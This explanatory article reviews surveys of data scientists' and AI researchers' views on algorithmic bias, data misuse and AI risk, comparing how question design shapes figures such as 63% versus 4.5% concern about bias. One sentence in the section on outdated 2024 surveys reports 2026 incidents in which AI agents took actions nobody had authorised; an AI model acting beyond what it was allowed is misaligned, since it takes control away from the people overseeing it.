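# Surveys of data scientists' ethical beliefs and practices, and what they imply for machine learning

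## What do these surveys measure, and whom do they ask?

Software companies, universities and professional groups survey people who build machine learning systems about their ethical beliefs and practices. Machine learning software finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, for example to identify spam or predict which borrowers will repay. The questions cover the unfair treatment of groups, the use of personal data, and who should be responsible for the results. Companies began asking data scientists these questions around 2017.

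Most of the evidence about responsible AI work in companies is what people say about their own jobs, because researchers seldom get to watch them work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher sits with people while they work and asks them about it.

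Job titles in the field are used loosely. A practitioner is anyone whose job is to build, adapt, test or deploy machine learning systems, including data scientists, engineers and applied researchers. An AI researcher is someone who publishes research on AI. Many people are both, but a survey that recruits from a list of published authors reaches a different group than one using a list of software users.

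### What a data scientist does, and where things can go wrong

Before a model can rank loan applicants for a bank, someone has to define "good applicant" as something a computer can predict, such as full repayment within three years or profit to the bank. These definitions can conflict, because a borrower who pays late fees for years may be profitable to the bank and also in serious trouble.

The data scientist then gathers and cleans records of past loans. Respondents to Anaconda's *State of Data Science* (2022), a poll by a company that distributes data science software, reported spending about 38% of their working time preparing and cleaning data, and 26% choosing, training and deploying models. After cleaning the records, the data scientist divides them into three parts: one to train the model, one to choose between versions of it, and one set aside until the end to test it on cases that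 were not used to build it. The model gives each applicant a score, so someone has to pick the cut-off above which the bank lends. Once the model is in use, the team should keep monitoring it, because next year's applicants may differ from last year's.

Unfairness can enter at nearly every one of these steps. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish six sources, and all six are easy to find at the bank:

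- Historical bias is present even when the data are perfectly accurate. If employers have long underpaid one group, its members have lower incomes, and the model will rank them lower.
- Representation bias comes from thin data on some people. The bank knows how a loan turned out only for applicants it accepted, so groups it used to turn away hardly appear in the records.
- Measurement bias comes from a poor stand-in for the quantity of interest, such as a loan officer's old rating used in place of actual repayment.
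- Aggregation bias comes from forcing one model on unlike people. An irregular income may be a warning sign in an office worker and normal in a fruit picker.
- Evaluation bias comes from testing on the wrong cases or with the wrong yardstick, for instance overall accuracy, which can look excellent while the model fails a small group.
- Deployment bias arises when people use the model for something else, as when a branch starts setting interest rates with a score that the team built for approvals.

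These problems should be kept separate because a remedy for one does not fix another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles too often. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that ranks job candidates and marks women down. It doesn't help, because the model learned from ratings that humans assigned, and more ratings from the same source carry the same prejudice. A survey answer like "we collect more balanced data" could come from either engineer.

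Data misuse happens in other ways, mostly when people collect or reuse data. The bank might buy location histories from a weather app whose users never agreed to their sale to lenders. It might search its customers' payments, which it records to run their accounts, for signs of illness. Or the data scientist might report only the months in which the model tested well.

### The main terms

Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a system treats or performs for different groups of people, where someone judges the differences to be unfair. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave a deliberately broad answer when product managers asked what they meant by fairness. Their answer covered any case where systems "perform differently for different groups in ways that may be considered undesirable", without specifying who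 makes that judgement.

Data misuse means collecting, using or analysing data without proper consent, for a purpose people did not agree to, or in a way that misleads. Surveys usually divide it into separate categories. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts informed consent and control over personal data under "privacy", and the lawful use and reuse of data under "data stewardship". A respondent who ticks "privacy" on a list of concerns may mean either of these, or may be thinking of hackers.

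A bias check is any deliberate test of a dataset or model for unfair differences between groups; researchers also call it fairness testing. Stanford HAI gives the example of a bank that compares approval rates and error rates across demographic groups before it puts a credit-scoring model to use. Such a comparison needs a fairness metric, a number that compares a model's outcomes or errors across groups, and there are many to choose from. Two common ones are:

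- Demographic parity: P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)
- Equality of opportunity: P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A model that approves exactly those people makes no mistakes at all. It satisfies equality of opportunity, since everyone who would repay gets a loan in both groups. It fails demographic parity, with approval rates of 80% and 50%. Two data scientists could each truthfully answer that they check for bias, run different checks on the same model and come to opposite verdicts. (The second metric is also hard for a real bank to compute, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.)

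Responsible AI, the loosest of these terms, is the usual industry name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability in AI systems. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) write that it has no universally accepted definition. They based their own on seven principles from a European Commission expert group and added company governance and the attitude of company leaders. An executive who reports progress on responsible AI may mean a bias check or a training course.

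### Four kinds of survey

Yearly polls by software companies are the most visible of these surveys. For its *2020 State of Data Science* (2020), Anaconda recruited people through social media and its email list and offered them entry into a prize draw. Students, academics and people in commercial jobs each got some questions of their own. In the 2022 edition, only about one respondent in six was a data scientist; nearly as many were students, and business analysts and product managers also answered. These polls reach people in insurance, retail and government whom academics rarely find. But they capture the opinion of one company's audience, and the company can change both the audience and the questions. Anaconda's *State of Data Science & AI Report* (2025) drew on responses from 211 people, a small fraction of the earlier numbers, and mostly covered their organisations' strategy and policies.

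Academic surveys of practitioners tend to be smaller and more detailed. Holstein and colleagues first interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products, then turned the themes of those interviews into a questionnaire, which 267 people answered in enough detail to count. People in any role on a product team could take part. The researchers emailed contacts at more than 40 companies, asked them to pass the link on to colleagues, and posted it on social media and on the forums of Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. With this method, known as snowball sampling, we can't tell how well the survey's percentages represent the profession. But the researchers asked what teams did and what they lacked at each stage of the work, from collecting data to fixing a faulty product, which makes the survey far better than a poll for learning where bias checks fail.

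Surveys of published AI researchers have the clearest starting list, because papers name their authors. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed nearly 100,000 people in the summer of 2024, chosen at random from those with AI papers in an online repository. They received 4,260 usable responses, about three quarters from people in universities and research organisations. Many earlier surveys of this population asked for forecasts, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for opinions about risks, benefits and responsibilities, and borrowed some questions from surveys of the British public to compare the two groups' answers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey on similar topics, sampled people who had published at the leading machine learning conferences.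 Studies like these are the best guide to opinion in the research field, but a poor guide to what happens at a bank, where most of the people building a loan model have never published anything.

Executives answer the last kind of survey on behalf of their whole company. Reuel and colleagues, from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture, hired an outside firm to recruit 1,000 top executives familiar with their company's decisions on responsible AI. They excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million and concentrated on those that had already identified risks from AI or expected regulation. Only this kind of survey gives a broad view of company policy, budgets and formal rules. But an executive may know that a rule exists without knowing whether anybody follows it.

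In that survey, Reuel and colleagues gave a company 100 points for each safeguard it said it had fully put into operation and 0 for anything less, and averaged the results. They counted only safeguards against risks that the executive had already picked out as relevant, so a high score means that a company deals with the risks it recognizes. If the bank's executive does not think discrimination is a risk for the bank, the average includes no safeguards against it, and the bank loses no points for having none.

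### Belief, individual practice and organisational practice

The questions measure three separate things: what people believe, what they do, and what their organisations have in place. The Kaggle (2018) questionnaire covers the first two, with one item on how important people consider fairness and bias in algorithms and another on the share of their own data projects in which they had looked for unfair bias. Deng and colleagues separate two kinds of belief. Awareness means that a person has heard of an issue and sees that it matters to the organisation, while attitude means how much weight the person gives it against speed or accuracy.

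The gap between belief and practice is the difference between what people say matters and what they or their organisations report doing. Such a gap is not necessarily hypocrisy, as two questions from Anaconda's 2020 poll show. The company asked what respondents considered "the biggest problem to tackle in the AI/ML area today", with social impacts from bias among the options. It also asked whether their data science team was "working on solutions to address data bias or model explainability".

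Suppose a data scientist at the bank picks bias for the first question and answers no to the second. Both answers can be honest, because the first question is about the entire field of AI and the second is about one team. She may have no say over what her team works on. The bank's compliance department may run the bias checks, so applicants are protected even though she answers no. Her team may predict how much cash each branch needs, which involves no applicants to treat unfairly. Or she may have tried to check for bias and found no usable records of applicants' race or sex. Holstein and colleagues found that teams often had such information only for whole areas or populations. Conversely, someone who cares little about bias may run the check every month because the bank requires it.

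A charge of hypocrisy would require evidence that someone who endorses a check had control of a project and the means to run the check, but didn't run it. Hardly any published percentage isolates that case. Some also mix what respondents do with what their organisations do. In 2022 Anaconda asked what measures against bias "you or your institution use", so a yes could describe the respondent's work or another department's. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, summarised its survey of machine learning adoption by reporting that respondents at experienced companies check for bias and, in the next sentence, that respondents' organisations do.

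### Why the questions appeared in 2017 and 2018

CrowdFlower, a company that prepares training data, ran an early survey in February and March 2017. It asked data scientists which of several issues they personally thought might be ethical problems with AI (Ramel, 2017, *Data Scientists Worry About Human Bias in Machine Learning, AI-Based Warfare*). CrowdFlower said it asked because ethics came up in practically every article about AI. It also had a commercial reason, since it went on to argue in its report that unbiased models depend on sound training data.

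The news soon gave others reason to ask about ethics. In November 2017, *When Data Science Destabilizes Democracy and Facilitates Genocide* (Thomas, 2017) listed harms from data science for others in the field. Facebook had shown Russian propaganda to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and lies on the site were contributing to the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Software that courts used to predict reoffending was twice as likely to wrongly mark Black defendants as high risk. Two months later, the programmers' website Stack Overflow launched its yearly survey with new questions on AI and on ethics in coding (*Take the 2018 Developer Survey*, 2018). CrowdFlower, by then renamed Figure Eight, gave algorithmic bias its own heading in that year's report, with the subtitle "Are we still in denial?" (*The 2018 Data Scientist Report is Here*, Figure Eight, 2018).

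Law and company policy came slightly too late to explain the first polls, but they help to explain why the surveys continued. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts what organisations may do with personal data, took effect in May 2018. Deng and colleagues found that privacy was the main concern practitioners raised in the early studies, because of this law and a similar one in California. For their review, they searched for studies from 2018 onward because most technology companies started to take up responsible AI that year, and many British and American practitioners first encountered the subject through a new company policy. Academic studies took a little longer to appear. Deng and colleagues found two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

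## What do data scientists and AI researchers say worries them?

### Bias in the early polls

In 2017, CrowdFlower asked 179 data scientists what "might be issues regarding ethics and AI". Ramel reported that 63% chose human bias or prejudice programmed into machine learning, and 49% chose the use of AI in warfare and intelligence. About two in five chose the displacement of workers, and about as many chose the impossibility of programming a moral code that everyone accepts. Fewer chose privacy and prediction in medicine (26%) or self-driving cars (21%).

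Respondents could tick several boxes, and these shares add up to 242%. Because of the words "might be", someone who had read one article about biased software could tick the same box as someone who was very worried about it. With only 179 respondents, the 63% could easily be off by seven points in either direction, even if CrowdFlower had chosen them at random.

Two years later, in September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers about a longer list of problems for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Each person saw five issues picked at random, so about 170 people rated each one. Bias in criminal justice had the highest average, 2.59. Bias in hiring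 averaged 2.18 and came twelfth, ahead only of competition between the United States and China.

The order at the top means little, because the safety of self-driving cars scored 2.58, failures of critical AI systems 2.57, data privacy 2.55 and mass surveillance 2.53, and differences that small could be chance. But researchers worried a good deal less about bias in hiring than about bias in criminal justice, and that gap of 0.4 is much too large to be chance. The American public rated the two almost equally. In a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 US adults a similar question, hiring bias averaged 2.54 and criminal justice bias 2.53.

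Zhang and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Perhaps researchers thought that a wrong criminal sentence does more harm than a lost job, or that companies could fix hiring software without much help. A poll that lists "bias" only once can't show this difference between criminal justice and hiring. Men gave scores about 0.3 points lower than other respondents, and according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 91% of the sample were men, so a more balanced sample would probably have rated everything as more important.

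Anaconda's polls asked people to choose only one answer for the biggest problem in AI and machine learning. The 2020 poll had 2,360 participants from more than 100 countries (Anaconda, 2020). *How Gen Z Can Fix AI’s Ethics Problem*, by the company's chief executive (Wang, 2020), reported that 27% of 1,592 people picked the social impacts of bias in data and models. In the 2021 poll, which had 4,299 respondents, the share was 31%, according to BigDATAwire's *Anaconda’s 2021 State of Data Science Report Highlights Support for Open Source* (2021). Privacy came next with 21%, followed by job loss from automation (19%), information warfare (15%) and a lack of diversity and inclusion (10%). The four-point rise in concern about bias may have more to do with who responded than with a change in opinion, since Anaconda polls its own followers and 27% of the 2021 respondents were students.

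These figures are now dated, and Anaconda's later questions don't continue the series. In 2022 bias was still a topic, but Wang told VentureBeat's *What are data scientists’ biggest concerns?* he was surprised that two thirds of respondents thought the biggest barrier to using data science was too little investment in data engineering and tools. For its *7th Annual State of Data Science Report* (2025), Anaconda asked about people's biggest concerns "regarding regulations for AI". Of four options, transparency and explainability got 38%, and bias and fairness got 36%. That 36% doesn't show a further rise from 31%, because the question was about regulation and the options didn't include privacy or jobs. In Anaconda's *8th Annual State of Data Science Report* (2025), 26% of respondents gave difficulty in showing a return on investment as a top concern about AI risk.

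### How practitioners differ from the public

The industry polls had no comparison group, so they can't be used to judge whether people who build AI care more about fairness than other people do. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) gave the same questionnaire to 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, often labelling data for AI) and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140.

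All respondents first picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Among the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the public. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

The researchers then described particular systems and asked how important certain values were in each. One was bank software that automatically rejects thousands of loan applications. For these systems, practitioners rated most of the values as less important than the public did. They rated fairness about six points lower on a 100-point scale, after Jakesch and colleagues adjusted for the type of system and for respondents' sex, race, politics and experience.

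Practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did but rated it less important. Both results can hold because respondents could choose only five of the twelve values, which revealed their priorities, but could rate any number of them as important. Practitioners gave fairness higher priority among the values than the public did, but they attached less importance to the set as a whole. Reporting either result alone would be misleading.

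Some of the difference between practitioners and the public comes from politics and demographics. In the sample, 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the groups valued fairness. The practitioner group also had fewer women and Black respondents, who tended to give higher ratings, and this accounts for about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings overall. Surprisingly, personal experience of discrimination did not make people more likely to put fairness ahead of performance.

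In the last task, respondents chose between conflicting values. When they were told that treating everyone equally might make predictions less accurate, they tended to favour fairness at the bank and accuracy at a medical clinic. Most also put privacy ahead of fairness when a fairer system would need more sensitive data. This is a problem for anyone who wants more bias checks, because those checks often need such data.

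The practitioner sample is the weak part of this study. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter and 19 through mailing lists at one large technology company, and they relied on self-reported expertise. They also learned little about why people answered as they did. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of practitioners who build AI agents, makes this criticism and examines how practitioners justify their priorities.

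### The University College London survey

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) is the largest of those that asked researchers what worries them. It ran in English only, from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (March 2025), and a paper on researchers' worries followed in March 2026. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 81% men and worked in at least 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%).

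Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. The figures were 57% and 28% when Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public.

The public and AI researchers were much closer on harms. Given a list of negative impacts, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely because one survey was global and the other national, though they found no substantial differences between researchers based in Britain and those elsewhere.

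The researchers also answered an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260, 3,718 wrote something. The team tried topic-modelling software on the answers, found it unhelpful, and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for a single answer. These are the ten most common topics (several others tied with the last two at 4.0%), plus existential risk:

| Worry | Share of answers |
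|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk (catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI) | 3.4% |

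Bias came eighth, with about 170 people, though the exact figure depends on how the coders sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, describes reading thousands of answers over a summer and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Inequality, for example, was a separate category with 3.8%, and another coder might have counted some of those answers as bias. The categories' shares add up to about 137%, so many answers fell into more than one category, and some of the 170 people probably mentioned other concerns besides bias.

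Women were twice as likely as men to write about bias (8% versus 4%). If equal numbers of men and women had responded, about 6% overall would have written about bias, making it the fifth most common concern.

Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Karanam notes that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind. Many of the sources of bias that Suresh and Guttag list arise before a system is used, while a team is choosing its data and building its model. When asked for their greatest worry, researchers tend to name other people's behaviour more readily than mistakes they could make themselves.

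### Why bias gets 63% in one survey and 4.5% in another

A third survey shows that concern about bias did not collapse between 2017 and 2024, although the CrowdFlower and UCL figures together suggest that it did. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center from August to October 2024, starting less than a month after the UCL survey closed. The experts all lived in the United States and were drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Of these experts, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI.

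Most of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. CrowdFlower's respondents could tick bias along with several other boxes, whereas UCL's had to name one thing. Suppose 60 researchers out of 100 think bias is a serious problem, but 55 of those 60 are more worried about something else. If they all answer honestly, 60% will tick bias on a list, but only 5% will name it as their greatest worry.

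Lists also remind respondents of their concerns, so a researcher who would tick "bias" on a list may not think of it when given an empty box. And a short list groups related worries under one label, while 51 categories separate them.

The UCL survey has the best evidence that people report different worries when they tick harms on a list than when they answer in their own words. The use of data without consent was among the three harms respondents ticked most often, but in their own words only 4.0% raised privacy and 1.1% raised problems with training data. Because the same people answered both kinds of question, a difference in who responded can't explain the gap.

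Anaconda's question falls between the open question and the ratings and tick-lists, since respondents chose one problem from a short list, and its results of 27% and 31% fall in between too. I would use the ratings and tick-lists to guess whether a data scientist would approve of a colleague's proposed bias check. The open question is probably a better guide to what she would choose to work on if she had a free week.

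Pew also surveyed 5,410 US adults, and 55% of both the public and experts were highly concerned about bias. McClain and colleagues report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Data misuse highly concerned 60% of experts and a larger share of the public. The groups differed far more on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts.

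Among the experts, women were much more worried than men about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. Among the public, most of these gender differences were minimal. Only 27% of the women experts thought that the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. Too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their views separately, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence on bias. Pew also did not weight the expert answers, so strictly the results represent only the experts who responded.

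Researchers can have these worries and still be enthusiastic about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who grouped people by their answers about risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public, and about 10% were sceptical, compared with 25% of the public.

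### Should surveys ask for worries or for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3.4% figure for existential risk as a correction to a public debate that dwells on extinction. They also criticise a survey that had given a different impression, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

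The UCL team objects that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a single probability reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they disagree, and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risk is. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replied to several such criticisms before the UCL paper came out. She accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still informative, because people have often claimed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and because any AI policy rests on somebody's guess about the future. She responds to the concern about sample bias by pointing out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had given little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human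 machines had the same median of 5%. She also claims a higher response rate than UCL's.

Grace's team also tested the wording of the extinction question by giving different versions to random parts of the sample, and the answers were similar. Wording had more effect on a question about timing. When the team asked researchers for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it named the years and asked for the probabilities, the answer was 34 years away. Grace also cites an experiment by other researchers in which a group's extinction estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million when it first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". She doubts that many studies would reproduce an effect that large. Still, I would take the 5% as a sign that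 researchers do not dismiss the risk, and put little weight on the number itself.

The UCL team is less convincing when it says that the survey had no room for other risks, because Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Bias that makes unjust situations worse, with discrimination in hiring as the example, came sixth, just above a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals.

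So both surveys found false information high on the list and catastrophe from advanced AI well below it. Grace writes that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction. The meaning of the 3.4% is still disputed. It is the share of answers that brought up existential risk when people could name only one worry, and the share who take the risk seriously could be many times larger. Bias came up in only 4.5% of answers, yet Pew's figure for concern about it was 55%, so a low share doesn't show that existential risk is a fringe concern. Karanam also cautions that the 3.4% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group wrote about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

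### What the 2024 surveys are too old to capture

UCL and Pew finished asking researchers these questions in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use and before the 2026 incidents in which agents took actions nobody had authorised. Newer polls tend to cover other topics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened in April 2026, but its questions are about capabilities, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete. (The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours.) Grace repeated her survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon".

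I suspect alignment and control would now get more than 4.0% on UCL's open question. If so, the share for bias could fall even if researchers cared about it as much as in 2024, because anyone naming a single greatest worry has to leave out the others.

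## How many check their models for bias, and has that changed?

When Anaconda asked people in 2020, 2021 and 2022 to name the biggest problem in AI and machine learning, bias was the most common answer each time. Far fewer said their organisation had addressed it, with 15% reporting a solution in 2020 and only 10% reporting at least one step in 2021. Academics who interview practitioners report more progress, with bias checks becoming routine at many companies from about 2023. The surveys and interviews covered different people, questions and years, so their results don't form a single trend.

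### How 10% and 40% came from the same answers

In 2020, Anaconda asked 1,216 people whether their data science team was working on solutions for bias or for explainability (the ability to show why a model reached a decision). In 2021, it asked 2,135 people a similar question. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| | Already in place | Planned within 12 months | No plan | Don't know |
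|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, 2020 | 15% | 23% | 39% | 24% |
| Bias, 2021 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Explainability, 2020 | 19% | 35% | 27% | 19% |
| Explainability, 2021 | 10% | 31% | 31% | 27% |

Anaconda's *2021 State of Data Science Report* reported that 10% of respondents worked at organisations that had already acted on bias. Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science Report* gave a figure of about 40% from the same answers, and VentureBeat reported that 40% of organisations were planning or doing something about bias.

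Both figures are correct. Of the 2,135 people, about 210 said their organisation had taken at least one step, and about 640 said it planned to. Together they make about 850 people, or 40%, but three quarters of them were reporting only plans.

The 40% also looks less like progress beside the 2020 total of 38%, when 15% had a solution and 23% planned one. Anaconda's press release (2021) called the rise in the share with plans, from 23% to 30%, encouraging. But plans seem to have been a poor guide to what teams would do. If everyone who planned a solution in early 2020 had delivered it within a year, about 38% would have had one when the next survey ran in April and May 2021. Only 10% did. Different people answered the second survey, so nobody can trace what became of each plan, but the gap is so large that it would be unwise to count intentions as practice.

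### Did bias checks decline between 2020 and 2021?

The fall from 15% to 10% doesn't show that companies were giving up on bias checks, because Anaconda changed the wording of the question and the mix of people who answered changed too. The fall is too large to be an accident of sampling. If Anaconda had drawn both samples at random, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about two and a half points.

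In 2020, respondents could say that they had "already implemented a solution". Anaconda's follow-up question suggests that "solution" meant software. Among people who had or planned solutions for fairness or explainability, half chose open-source tools, 38% built their own and 12% bought a commercial product. In 2021, the option became "already implemented at least one step". A data scientist at a bank who compares approval rates for men and women in a spreadsheet every few months might not call the spreadsheet a solution, but she could honestly call it a step. The new wording was easier to satisfy, so on its own it should have raised the share of respondents who chose that option.

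The most likely remaining explanation is a change in who answered the survey. Among the data scientists who responded, the share working in a central data science team fell from 28% in 2020 to 20% in 2021, and people in those teams are probably more likely to know about checks on models. Across the whole sample, the share with a doctorate fell from about one in five to one in ten, partly because more students took part. More people also said they didn't know what their team was doing about bias. With the "don't know" answers left out, the fall is only a little smaller, from about 20% to 14%, so the increase in those answers can't account for all of it.

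Anaconda suggested that the pandemic might explain the parallel fall in explainability solutions. Among respondents whose organisations had cut investment in data science, 35% said projects were on hold indefinitely or for an extended period. Such delays could explain why few teams finished new solutions, but not why the share who had already finished would shrink, unless teams abandoned the solutions they had.

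Anaconda also surveyed individuals but reported the results as if they described organisations. Anaconda (2020) said of the first survey that only a minority of organisations had solutions for bias (15%) or explainability (19%). If 20 people from one large bank answered, that bank was counted 20 times, and its employees could contradict one another. Size did seem to matter, since in 2021 respondents from organisations with more than 10,000 employees were the most likely to report at least one step against bias. However, the most common answer from employees of large organisations was still "I don't know".

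### Why the 2022 figures look so much better

In 2022 Anaconda stopped asking about plans. Its chief executive told VentureBeat that the company already knew organisations had plans and now wanted to see "what actions they took, if any". Anaconda therefore gave 1,578 people a list of measures against bias and let them tick several:

- 31% evaluated their methods of collecting data against internal standards.
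- 25% assessed datasets for bias by hand.
- 19% ran a suite of statistical fairness tests.
- 15% had a centre of excellence, meaning a central team of specialists.
- 24% had no standards or measures.
- 15% were not sure.

About 61% of respondents ticked at least one measure, if nobody in the last two groups also ticked one. That would be a sixfold rise from 10% a year earlier, which is hard to believe. More likely, people given a list are reminded of work they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as a step against bias.

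The list also includes work that may have little to do with comparing groups of people. For example, a bank's internal standards for data collection might cover consent and missing values but not race or sex. Only manual assessment and statistical tests are clearly bias checks. Respondents could tick both, so between 25% and about 44% reported at least one bias check. This range is the best estimate in Anaconda's series because the question named the activity.

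However, some of the people with no measures may have had little reason to use any. Of the same 1,578 people, 24% said they did not put models into production, and a model that isn't in production can't, for example, turn down a loan applicant.

### Can we subtract practice from concern?

In the 2022 survey, 32% of respondents picked the social impacts of bias as the biggest problem in the field, and 19% said they or their institution ran statistical fairness tests. The 13-point difference is not a sound measure of the gap between belief and practice. Anaconda drew a similar contrast in 2020, describing a "disconnect" between worry about bias and privacy, and the small share of organisations with solutions.

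Subtracting the 19% from the 32% doesn't give the real gap, because the 32% leaves out people who consider bias serious but rank something else higher, and the 19% includes people who don't care about bias but work at companies that test for it. The two groups may not even overlap, in which case the real gap would be much wider than 13 points.

A better design asks each person about both belief and practice and compares the two answers. Kaggle's 2018 survey, with 23,859 responses, asked about both, so an analyst can count the people who call fairness very important but have never looked for bias. An analyst can't get that number from totals like Anaconda's, however many people answer.

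### What product teams reported in 2018

Holstein and colleagues asked narrower questions in their survey of 267 practitioners, and several of the results are percentages of a subgroup. Of all respondents, 65% said their teams had some control over how they collected and curated data. Of those, 58% said they considered fairness at this stage, which is about 38% of the whole sample. Some of these teams may have discussed fairness without testing for bias.

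About 30% used metrics or performance targets to monitor fairness. This is a stricter standard than considering fairness, because a team with a metric has to choose what to measure and keep measuring it.

Even fewer respondents, 21%, said that their teams had tried to fix fairness issues found in their products, which would be about 56 people. Of these, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. More data suits a problem like the smile detector's, but not one like the hiring model's.

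Even a team that knows what data it needs may struggle to get it. Holstein and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on software that scores essays. To score African American students fairly, the team needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but these were very rare in its data. The interviewee wanted a way to tell which schools to collect from without first paying people to score every essay. This team could truthfully say in a survey that it considers fairness when it collects data, and its software could still be unfair.

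These figures come mostly from people at large companies and predate most of the current tools and laws. They are a useful baseline for measuring change if a later survey can be compared with them.

### The case that practice became more formal

Deng and colleagues make the fullest case for change in their review of 161 studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer science databases, and checked the first 300 results of each search in databases for other fields. Then they followed citations forwards and backwards until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers that reported on people who work on AI in industry. Two of the nine reviewers took notes on every paper, and the whole team helped sort the notes into themes.

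In the early studies, bias checks were rare and improvised. Many participants said they had never done one. Those who had were usually reacting to a public incident or acting on their own because they cared about the subject. Some developers came across a possible bias "by happenstance", and some informal assessments began in "water cooler conversations". Some companies told their staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harmful bias.

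In studies from 2023 onwards, Deng and colleagues find more established procedures. Some fairness specialists had built pipelines, which are fixed sequences of tests that a team can rerun on each new model. Some developers described testing as a habit, especially where their employers supported them in learning fairness software. In studies from 2024 and 2025, many teams looked for bias in their training data while they were still deciding what the model should predict. A bank, for example, would do this while choosing whether to predict repayment or profit, when the choice is still easy to change.

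Documentation changed in a similar way. In the early studies, many teams kept no record of how they had chosen their data or metrics, and existing records were patchy and seldom mentioned fairness. Later studies describe standard records of model outputs and internal databases of problems users reported. For some practitioners, good documentation had become a performance target, which gave them a reason to maintain it.

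The later studies also include new jobs, such as responsible AI engineer, AI ethics specialist and policy analyst, while the early ones mostly describe volunteers. Explainability work became more formal too. In an early study of 22 practitioners, people invented their own ways of interpreting models because their companies had no process for it. By 2025, practitioners in Germany described formal requirements from regulators, clients and their companies' ethics policies.

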